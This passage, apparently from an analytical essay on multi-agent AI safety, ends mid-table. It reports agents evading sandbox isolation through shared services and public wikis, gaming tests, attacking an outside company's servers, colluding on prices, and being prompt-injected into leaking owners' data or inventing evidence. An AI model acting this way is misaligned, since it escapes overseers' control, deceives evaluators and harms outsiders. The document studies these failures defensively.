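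An agent may therefore often finish harmful work that it would almost never start. But the test probably overstates how often this would happen between agents. A model with weakened safety training wrote the unsafe work, and each agent received it as its own earlier history. The agent might have been less likely to continue the same work if it had arrived in a message from another agent.

### The arithmetic of spread

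Suppose each compromised agent sends a harmful message to k others, and each message compromises its reader with probability p. Each compromised agent then compromises kp others on average. If k is 5 and p is 0.1, the first agent compromises 0.5 others on average, those compromise 0.25 more, and so on. The expected total, including the first agent, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − kp) = 2 agents. Without messages, the total stays at 1, so isolation prevents one compromise on average.

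If p is 0.3 instead, each compromised agent compromises 1.5 others on average, and the tenth round alone would add an average of about 58. A large outbreak isn't certain, because the early attempts may fail. The first agent's five messages all fail 17% of the time (0.7^5). Including those times, the spread dies out in about 32% of cases. Otherwise, it keeps growing until it starts to run out of new agents to reach.

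The threshold is kp = 1, and just below it, small changes in k or p have a large effect on the expected total. With five contacts per agent, raising p from 0.1 to 0.18 increases the expected total from 2 agents to 10. If p is 0.3, cutting each agent's contacts from five to two lowers kp from 1.5 to 0.6, which prevents the outbreak and leaves an expected total of 2.5 agents. Removing the last two contacts lowers the expected total by another 1.5 agents.

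Wu and colleagues derive the same threshold and show that k also depends on how long a compromised agent keeps running. If the agent contacts one new agent a minute and its operator takes five minutes on average to stop it, k is 5. Stopping it in two minutes on average would reduce k to 2 without removing any links.

This arithmetic assumes that every message reaches a new agent, but agents in a small team soon contact each other again, which slows the spread. It also assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts, although an orchestrator may have far more than the agents below it. Finally, it assumes that p is constant, but p may fall if agents weaken the message by rewording it.

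The most doubtful assumption is that agents are compromised independently. Many agents run on the same model, so a message that fools one may well fool the others. In the extreme case, one attack in ten works on every agent and the other nine work on none. The average p is still 0.1, which suggests an expected total of 2, but any attack that has compromised one agent will compromise every agent it reaches. A low average success rate is therefore weak evidence that a network of near-identical agents is safe.

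### Messages that spread in practice

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and could post on a forum, send direct messages, spend money and trade goods. The agents ran on several OpenAI models and had weeks of conversation history.

In one test, the researchers sent one agent a single message, presented as a game, with instructions to fetch the owner's private data, send the data back and pass the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. This used over 100 calls to language models, charged to the agents' owners.

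Each agent in this test forwarded the message to one other, and every recipient obeyed, so k and p were both 1. The number of agents passing on the message at any moment stayed constant, but the attack still collected data from six owners instead of one. The test shows that an attack can travel through agents' ordinary ability to look up and message colleagues, without any flaw in the software. With only six agents and one message, it can't establish how often such attacks succeed.

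Another of Microsoft's attacks worked only because agents could message each other. The attacker asked one agent to befriend a second and report what it learned. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability arrangements, which the first agent passed to the attacker. The second agent never had contact with the attacker, and nothing in the first agent's questions showed who had prompted them. In another test, the researchers used one agent to plant a false accusation, which drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some of those agents invented supporting evidence.

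*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about success rates. It tested self-spreading attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active copies. On a closed test network, the attacks succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five language models. If that rate held at every step, an agent that reached two others would give a kp of about 1.3, above the threshold. In practice the chains weakened, mainly where a model had to write the message out again, although some lasted for five steps. OpenClaw's own sandbox blocked the attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations examined used effective controls.

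### How easily the spread can be stopped

The danger looks smaller in the experiments in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026). *Mind Viruses* studies ideas and goals that an agent adopts and then encourages other agents to adopt, and concludes that these pose "a real but currently limited risk".

Their first experiment used teams of six coding agents, one of which had instructions to spread an ideology. The researchers had a language model rewrite those instructions over several generations and kept the versions that spread the ideology best. Benign ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread widely. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on three of the six models tested, but agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Even where it spread, seriously harmful actions were rare. Ideas also spread much less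 when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to pass the idea on to the rest.

A second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs and then forgot the conversation, so an idea survived only if an agent had written it into its files. The experiment also included messages that told agents to carry out a specific action, and these kept spreading at a steady rate.

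Some agents copied the message into a file that the software loads as their standing instructions at every start. These agents passed it on successfully 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that stored it elsewhere. By the kp rule, the message keeps spreading if agents in the first group each meet two others, while those in the second would each have to meet six. Preventing agents from rewriting their own instructions might therefore slow the spread considerably without cutting any communication links.

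Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a simpler measure worked even better. They added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions, and the agents became almost completely immune. The protection held even when the researchers evolved new messages to overcome it. A warning like this brings p close to zero, so kp stays below 1 even for an agent with many contacts. The warning doesn't stop agents from cooperating, and if it works as well in real systems, isolation adds little protection against this kind of spread.

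It may not work as well against a determined attacker. The researchers say their method for writing the messages was sufficient for their experiments but far from optimal, and they developed most of the messages against only two models. A model's resistance to one kind of message also did not reliably predict its resistance to another. GPT-5.4 resisted the idea of AI dominance but was roughly as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages prompting an action.

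However, agents appear to be warier in more public settings. The same methods failed to produce a message that spread through a copy of a social network for agents, where other posts diluted the message and the agents were more distrustful. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at activity on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts to spread ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful.

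Cutting communication also stops agents from warning each other. In the chain experiment, agents that had received the warning often persuaded compromised ones to remove the planted text. On the platform tested by Microsoft Research, one agent's statement about privacy became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had previously worked. An operator can still warn isolated agents by editing their instructions, but has to notice the attack first.

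### Lone agents compared with networks

A network can also be easier to misuse than a lone agent even when nothing spreads through it. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared how a lone agent and 12 multi-agent designs handled the same harmful requests, which involved using a web browser, writing code or operating a desktop computer. The designs differed in how they divided the work, which agents could message each other and how much each agent could see. The study measured how often each system completed the harmful task and, separately, how well it did on legitimate work.

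They found that the networks were more vulnerable in most configurations, but the result depended heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, the networks completed more harmful tasks than the lone agent in 27 of the 36 combinations of design and type of work. With the newer GPT-5.4, the networks completed more in only 12 combinations, the same number in 20, and fewer in 4. The following table gives the share of harmful tasks that some of the GPT-4o systems completed.

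| Design | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent with all the tools | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Four specialists working in a fixed order | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists messaging each other freely | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Hagag and colleagues report that, in browser tests, attacks succeeded 3.8 times as often against an orchestrator with two specialists (38%) as against the lone agent (10%). The network also completed 95% of legitimate browser tasks, compared with the lone agent's 93%, so a company that tested only ordinary performance would have preferred the network. The gap in attack success was even wider in coding, where specialists working in a fixed order completed 4.5 times as many harmful tasks as the lone agent. The desktop figures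 are less reliable because they come from only 44 tasks, of which the lone agent completed two.

The likely explanation is that a lone agent sees the whole request and can recognise it as harmful. An orchestrator that fails to refuse may split the request into steps such as opening a page or filling in a box, and a specialist that sees only one step has little reason to object. In the browser tests, specialists that messaged each other freely could see the full goal, and they completed fewer harmful tasks than the lone agent. They were also harder to misuse than specialists under an orchestrator, which had less freedom to communicate.

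These results are weaker evidence for isolation than they appear. The lone agent had every tool, while most of the networks were made up of specialists that each had only some of the tools. The comparison therefore changes both which tools an agent has and whether it is connected to others, and it doesn't include isolated specialists. If isolated specialists had been included, a malicious user could have divided the harmful job by hand and given each one an innocent-looking part. The experiment supports letting at least one agent see the whole request, which cutting the links between specialists would not achieve.

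### What isolation leaves untouched

A failure can still start in an isolated agent, through planted text, a harmful request from its user, or its own bad decision. Wu and colleagues point out that even rare failures of this kind become likely over enough decisions, and cutting the links between agents doesn't change that.

An attacker who can contact many agents directly doesn't need them to contact each other. Suppose 100 isolated agents all read the same malicious email, and it compromises each with probability 0.1. The expected number of compromised agents is 10, compared with 2 in the earlier example, where p was the same and each agent had five contacts. Papadopoulos and colleagues make a similar point about social networks for agents, where an attacker could flood the site with posts instead of relying on agents to spread one.

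Isolation is most useful when outsiders can reach only a few agents and other agents hold the valuable permissions. A company might have one agent that answers the public and another that pays suppliers. If the public-facing agent can't message the payments agent, compromising it gives the attacker no route to the money. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect attackers to find spreading between agents more attractive as companies divide work in this way among more specialised agents.

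A single compromised agent may also be able to do all the damage an attacker wants. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that in current coding teams, taking over one agent gives an attacker access to the machine on which the whole team works. In experiments by Hagag and colleagues, lone agents completed between 0 and 27% of the harmful tasks, depending on the model and the type of work. If the payments agent reads a forged invoice and is allowed to pay any account, it can send the money to a criminal without messaging another agent. Preventing that requires a limit on which accounts it can pay, or a person who checks the payment.

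## Whether agents kept apart stay apart

Agents that can't message one another can still become linked through a channel nobody intended, an environment they all act in, or the model they all run on, although the case for isolation assumes they can't affect one another. Better engineering can close many unintended channels, but it does much less about a shared environment or model.

### The confinement problem

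Computer scientists faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run someone else's program without letting it leak the data it works with. Suppose a customer gives confidential accounts to someone else's tax program. The customer can stop the program from opening other files, but it might still send the accounts to its owner, probably without the customer ever finding out.

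Some of the routes Lampson listed are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the program's owner can read, or keeping it until the owner next runs the program. The program could also encode the data in the bill for its services, because the owner gets a copy. Or it could switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can decode the data from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody designed to carry information. The changes in speed can be very small, because a suitable code will get the message through the noise, though more slowly.

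The simplest remedy is to forbid the program from calling any other program. Lampson considered this "quite impractical", because even opening a file involves the operating system, which other programs also use. The alternative is to find every channel through the operating system and block each one. Lampson thought there were surprisingly many channels, though a finite number, and doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

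An easier option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Suppose a covert channel carries one bit per second and each character takes eight bits. A 100-character note would then take over 13 minutes to send, and 70,000 such notes would take about 21 months. That would make a busy exchange between agents impractical. But a 16-character password would get through in about two minutes, so limiting the rate gives little protection where a short message can cause harm.

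Lampson's program has an advantage over isolated agents because its owner knows where to look and the two sides can agree on a code in advance. Agents that start separately have to discover that others exist, find a place that the others also look at, and understand what they find there. Until 2026 it was reasonable to hope that these obstacles would keep them apart.

### Agents that found a message board

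In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models worked as agents in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate. But they shared one service, Artifactory, from which they could install software packages.

The agents had started using Artifactory to communicate two months earlier, during training. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an agent that needed a protein data file for its task on 12 May but couldn't reach it. The agent guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents came across such notes and began writing their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because the login OpenAI had given them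 all for installing packages also let them save files.

By 4 July, the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. OpenAI restarted the security tests on 7 July, and by the following evening agents had found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt service.

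OpenAI then invited in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. One of them, stuck on an impossible task, started the new message board with a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

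Many of these agents were trying to cheat on the test, and they came to believe that the AI company Hugging Face held clues to how the test was marked. About 700 of them joined an attack on the company, running their own code on 41 of its servers and obtaining some of its internal data. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

Even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents took part in the message board. Isolation held for most of them, but one agent is enough to start a board that others can find. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is about 0.1% with 10 agents and 86% with 20,000 (1 − 0.9999^20,000). A small company with a few agents can therefore rely on isolation with more confidence than a laboratory that runs thousands.

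Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. In the earlier calculation of spread, each compromised agent reached a fixed number of others, but a post on a shared board can reach every agent that reads the board. The 90% figure probably overstates how easily an ordinary agent would be drawn in, since many of these agents had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Some agents refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left.

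### Why the agents looked for each other

OpenAI's main explanation is that the agents had learned during training to cooperate. OpenAI trains some models to divide a job among several agents, which then exchange information through an official tool. When it searched its training records after the incident, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had found another way to communicate. An agent would leave a file in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself, and another agent would find the file and detect that it was not alone. Some of these agents earned rewards, which made the behaviour more likely. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common.

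Companies want models that work well in teams, and may use the same models for agents that they keep apart. If OpenAI's explanation is right, training a model for teamwork can make that separation less secure.

The tasks also contributed. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. An agent that can finish its job, or can stop and report that the job is impossible, has much less reason to look for help.

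### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI ran these tests without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that adding ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during the same test. The safeguards may do less to prevent an agent from leaving a note for another agent, since that is a much milder act than an attack.

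The models were also unusual. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available general model. The incident is weak evidence about less capable models.

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the model made errors and may have misled them. They could not question the research model. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the AI researcher David Krueger adds that such investigators depend on OpenAI for future access, which gives them a reason to stay on good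 terms with it.

These limits cast more doubt on the explanation than on the basic facts. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the message board. After tracing 100 random messages, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on it, so the message count is fairly reliable. But they did not investigate the training runs, so the claim that cooperation spread from team training rests on OpenAI's analysis alone. The transcripts also can't show why so many agents never used the board, because OpenAI mostly selected transcripts of agents that did.

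### A wiki and a code-sharing site

In September 2026, independent researchers reported a second group of agents that had found a way to communicate. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts on public sites, mostly on a German programming wiki that people had edited only 20 times in ten years. The agents had to answer a series of questions under a time limit by looking things up online. The researchers believe OpenAI meant the agents to be able to read the internet but not post to it.

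The first successful posts, on 24 May, were lists of links useful for the tasks. In mid-June the agents began addressing each other directly, asking for answers and pooling results. When the site's administrator started deleting pages, one agent made a backup for the others. This sequence, reported by researchers outside OpenAI, fits the company's account of agents that first leave notes and later discover that others read them. However, the researchers could see only the agents' posts, not the reasoning behind them.

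Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had used wikis in this way. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, counts at least a dozen sites besides the German one. Reuters lists among them a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, which an operator trying to list every channel in advance would probably not have thought of.

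The collusion.wiki researchers think these agents were probably separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If so, the wiki is the more worrying case for ordinary businesses that rely on isolation, even though it did less damage. The agents were looking up facts, a routine job that doesn't require hacking skills, and they still found a way to share answers.

Agents running on another company's model also left messages for each other. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a simulated network, with internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files, which later agents found and used.

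AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of a sandbox. The case shows how agents behave when the obvious channels are open, but it provides little evidence about how well closing those channels would keep agents apart. It does suggest that the habit of looking for other agents isn't unique to OpenAI's training.

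### Links through a shared environment

Some agents can't do their jobs without observing what other agents do. A pricing agent needs competitors' prices, and a trading program needs market data. Agents working on the same computer can also interfere with each other, and when Anthropic gave such agents conflicting goals, they sabotaged each other's work. In each case the environment is a channel, because one agent changes it and another observes the change.

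Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each agent resold goods bought at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents kept matching prices to the penny by using the public list of offers.

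Sellers can keep prices high without communicating. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of S in each round as long as they all charge the high price, so each gets S/n. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of S once, but the others then cut their prices and nobody makes a profit again. If a profit in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same profit now, staying at the high price is worth S/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = S/(n(1 − δ)). This is at least S when δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. The calculation assumes that sellers see each other's prices and care about future profits.

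Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with identical costs also charge the same price when they compete fiercely. To tell collusion from competition, a researcher has to check whether prices are higher than competition would allow and whether sellers punish anyone who undercuts them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues made that check with much simpler programs, which couldn't read or write text and could only set prices. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices that it and its rivals had charged recently. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tried another at random.

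After each round, the program updated one entry in the table:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α controls how quickly the program learns, and δ is again the weight it gives future profit. Suppose the old estimate is 100, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. If the program earns 8 and its best estimate for the next round is 105, the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.95 × 105), or about 100.8. Nothing in the formula refers to cooperation, and the programs started with no information about their market.

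The programs nevertheless learned to keep prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This pattern of punishment distinguishes collusion from a failure to learn. The effect weakened with more sellers, as the calculation above would suggest, but was still substantial with three or four.

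It is less clear how soon such programs would collude in a real market. Calvano and colleagues let them learn slowly, and a full run typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would last centuries at one price change a day. Prices started to rise much earlier, and software can change prices far more often than a shopkeeper, but the researchers leave the question of timing open.

Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on a ban on messages. Each program was built for a single purpose and had no messaging link to the others, yet they still colluded. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition law typically targets explicit agreements between sellers, so it would miss this kind of collusion. An operator could hide rivals' prices from each program, but a program that can't see those prices will be worse at selling.

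### The crash of May 2010

Programs can also interact through a market without learning anything. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, then quickly recovered to finish the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The SEC and CFTC, which oversee American trading in shares and futures respectively, traced the crash to an investor's order to sell 75,000 futures contracts whose value followed a broad index of share prices.

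The investor's program had one simple rule. It sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Other firms' high-speed programs bought some of the contracts and soon tried to resell them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that these programs then passed the same contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves.

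The selling rule worked badly with that kind of trading. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If the high-speed programs then doubled the volume by reselling to each other, the selling program would sell 1,800, even though no new investor wanted to keep the contracts. The combined selling pushed the price down by about 3% in a few minutes. Each program followed a rule that might have been harmless on a calmer day.

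Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the regulators' findings did not convince everyone in the business, so it would be unwise to blame the whole crash on one program. Whatever started the crash, the programs affected each other through prices and trading volume, without needing to exchange messages.

The regulators also acted on the market rather than on communication between the programs. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes new rules that required exchanges to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. Such a pause limits the damage from a harmful interaction even when nobody has predicted it.

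### Links through a shared model

Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake when they receive the same input. This is a common-cause failure. It doesn't require the agents to communicate, so keeping them apart doesn't prevent it.

Anthropic found that copies of a model make surprisingly similar choices. In one experiment, it started 30 agents at the same time and asked them to build a game. Eighteen gave their branch, a separate working copy of the code, the same name. In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Other agents could create anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program.

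Similar choices become harmful when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that repeated their requests up to 30 times a second. Repeating requests might have worked for one agent, but in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

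In the earlier example of 100 agents that each fail on 1% of days, an average of one agent fails per day whether the agents are independent or identical. The chance that all 100 fail on any given day is 1% if they are identical and receive the same inputs, but a negligible 0.01^100 if they are independent.

Real agents are likely to fall between these extremes. Suppose a tenth of each agent's failures come from a flaw they all share, and the rest are independent. The expected number of failures is still about one per day, but the chance that all 100 agents fail together is now about 0.1%, or one day in 1,000. Most of the time, such a company would see scattered, unrelated failures, and it would have little reason from its records to expect all 100 to fail at once.

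A shared flaw also weakens checks. Suppose one agent does a job and another checks it, each failing 1% of the time. Both fail in 1 case in 10,000 if their failures are independent, and in 1 case in 100 if they always fail together, which makes the check worthless. If they share only a tenth of their failures, both fail with a probability of about 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or 1 case in 925. An undetected error is then almost 11 times as likely as with independent failures.

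Anthropic's experiments don't establish the right fraction because they mostly recorded choices rather than errors. The agents also had nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude, but still to behave more alike than people would. Using different models for different agents should help, but Staufer and colleagues found that most leading products depend on the same three model families.

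Agents that run on the same model might even find unintended channels more easily, because an agent choosing where to leave a note may well pick the place where another copy would look. This is conjecture, but it would help explain how agents with no prior arrangement ended up on the same message board.

### Whether better isolation would have worked

A defender of isolation can reply, with good reason, that OpenAI simply isolated its agents badly. OpenAI gave thousands of agents the same login to Artifactory, a service where they could save files and which had access to the internet. One of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert recognised that agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory, but decided that the test could continue. OpenAI also had software for monitoring its agents' reasoning but did not run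 it on these tests. It estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI could have removed this channel by giving each agent a private copy of the packages it needed, so that no agent could see what another had saved. Lampson proposed much the same remedy in 1973 for a leak through shared files. Private copies cost more to run, but they don't make the agents less useful.

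Better design seems less likely to remove every channel. OpenAI's engineers had already repaired the service once, and agents were exchanging messages again about a day after testing resumed. But the engineers had been fixing a break-in, and their managers did not yet understand the importance of the message board, so the repair did not fairly test whether a determined effort could keep the agents apart. OpenAI now advises that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and is adding several independent barriers.

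Security specialists have similar doubts about how well sandboxes are separated from each other. Many sandboxes are containers, which keep programs separate but let them share the core of one operating system. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that "containers don't contain", because the shared core has flaws. Giving each agent a separate machine avoids this problem but costs more. OpenAI says its own improvements have taken substantial engineering work and delayed its research, and a smaller company might decide it can't afford them.

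The reply also fails for pricing agents and for agents that share a flaw. The public price list in Anthropic's game was working as intended, and so was the market in 2010 until the crash. Perfectly isolating 100 copies of one model would not stop them from misreading the same invoice.

### Whether narrower agents would have found the channels

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were single-purpose in the sense that each had one task and instructions that allowed only one way of solving it. OpenAI had also restricted what each agent could reach. These limits made the agents narrow, but the general model they ran on had the skills to get around the restrictions. Their job was also to break into software, so even an agent built only for that job would have had many of the same skills.

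The early notes are better evidence about everyday specialised agents, because the agent that asked for a protein file wasn't doing a security task and the agents on the German wiki were looking up facts. To use the board in Artifactory, an agent needed permission to save a file, enough understanding to guess that others might read it, and a reason to seek help. An agent built on a general model has that understanding whatever its job. Even an agent that sorts invoices can end up with a reason to seek help, for instance when an attachment is missing.

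An operator can more easily remove the permission. If the software around an agent lets it choose only from a short list of actions, such as "approve" or "send to a person", the agent can't leave a note, however capable its model. The operator has to make sure the restriction holds, because the agents on the wiki found a way to write through access intended only for reading. It would also help to include a "cannot complete this task" action and to limit how long the agent can keep trying.

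A model trained only for a narrow task would probably not have found the message boards. A program that can only extract dates and amounts from invoices has no concept of another agent and no language for asking it for help. But the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues built were even narrower, and they learned to coordinate through the prices they had to watch. Narrowness protects against channels outside an agent's job, but the operator has to check separately any channels the job requires.

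## Why agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together

If agents can become connected without anyone planning it, operators need to know whether agents that are safe alone stay safe once connected. A company that tests each of its agents separately and finds nothing wrong can't conclude that the whole group is safe, because a group can lack properties that all its members have.

Engineers use the word "composition" for joining components into a system. A property composes if the system has it whenever all the components do. Being made entirely of steel composes, but being light doesn't, because enough light parts make a heavy machine.

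### The smallest counterexample

Suppose one agent can read a company's private files but can't send anything outside the company. Another can email anyone but can't open the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but they can together if the file agent can pass text to the email agent.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this kind of case into a theorem. The method has four steps:

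1. Draw every ability or result as a point. Here the points are reading private files, emailing outsiders, and leaking a private file.
2. Draw links from abilities to whatever they make possible. A link may require several abilities, and it works only when all of them are present. The link to leaking a file requires both reading and emailing.
3. Mark the forbidden results, in this case the leak.
4. Start with an agent's abilities, add everything the links make possible, and repeat until nothing new appears. The agent is safe if the final set contains no forbidden result.

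The file agent starts with only the ability to read. The one link requires both reading and emailing, so it adds nothing and the agent passes the safety check. The email agent passes for the same reason. Together they have both abilities, so the link produces the leak and the combined set is unsafe.

Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together only if some link needs more than one ability. In simpler models, each link is an ordinary arrow, which means that one ability is enough to produce another. A group can then reach only what some member could already reach alone, so safe agents always form a safe group. An auditor using such a model would miss the leak because the model cannot represent it.

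Spera calls these simpler models "pairwise", a term that is easy to confuse with testing agents two at a time. Testing the file and email agents as a pair would catch their leak. But suppose the company also holds all outgoing mail until a third agent releases it. A leak now needs all three agents, so every pair passes. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and over a million groups in all, so testing every group soon becomes impractical. An easier method is to pool the abilities of all the agents that can reach each other and follow the links once. Extra abilities never make an unsafe set safe in this model, so if the whole group passes, every smaller group within it passes too.

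### What a tiny counterexample proves

Even a small counterexample refutes a general rule, so this one shows that a group of agents isn't necessarily safe just because each member passed its own test. Spera acknowledges that the observation is old, since security specialists have studied for decades how people combine permissions to gain access they shouldn't have.

The counterexample doesn't show how often the problem arises. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections, in which AI systems used several tools, and found that 42.6% contained at least one link that needed several abilities together. These were ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so they show that such links are common but not how often they are dangerous. Spera also identified many of the links with an automatic rule that still needs checking against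 independent data.

The model also treats being able to cause harm as the same as causing it. A real email agent might refuse to send a confidential file, or its software might block the attachment. But refusals are less reliable when each agent sees only a harmless-looking part of the job. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers divided the work among several Claude agents this way.

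The theorem supports isolating agents rather than connecting them, provided that the isolation holds. The file and email agents are safe as long as nothing can pass between them. The theorem doesn't support replacing them with one general agent, because an agent with both abilities would fail the test by itself.

### Secure components in an insecure system

In the 1980s, computer scientists found a subtler failure, in which connecting two systems reveals a secret even though neither system gains a new ability. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) addressed this problem for computers that handle both secret and public information. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, gives a full example of the failure.

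They reasonably define a system as secure if people without clearance can't use what they see to rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs. Machine A meets this definition. It counts every secret message it receives or sends, and at some point publicly announces "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" according to the count. The announcement reveals nothing about the incoming messages because A also sends secret messages at unpredictable times. An odd count might mean that one message came in, or that none came in and one went out. Machine B works the same way, except that it stops when it receives A's "stop".

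When the two machines are connected, each one's secret messages go to the other, and every message between them adds one to both counts. If they exchange three messages and nothing arrives from outside, both announce "odd". If one secret message also reaches A from outside, A has counted four and announces "even", while B still announces "odd". Anyone who sees two different announcements knows that a secret message came in from outside.

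Both machines still work as specified. Machine A's messages had hidden the incoming ones, but B now counts A's messages too, so comparing the counts reveals the incoming ones. The leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that it isn't difficult to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

Agents with no connection between them can cause a similar leak if an outsider combines their outputs. Suppose one agent publishes the average salary of a ten-person team as 50,000, and another publishes the average for nine of the same people as 48,000. The ten earn 500,000 in total and the nine earn 432,000, so the remaining person earns 68,000. Neither average reveals that salary on its own, and isolating the agents wouldn't prevent the leak.

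### Committees that depend on who goes first

Agents built on language models can also change their judgements when they read each other's work. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, using 5,760 invented loan applications that covered every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes.

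Four agents assessed each application. They ran on the same model, but each had instructions for a different role: consumer advocate, data scientist, regulatory compliance officer or risk manager. In one arrangement they worked in a chain, where each agent read the assessments of those before it and the last one decided. The researchers changed only the order of the agents.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
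|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
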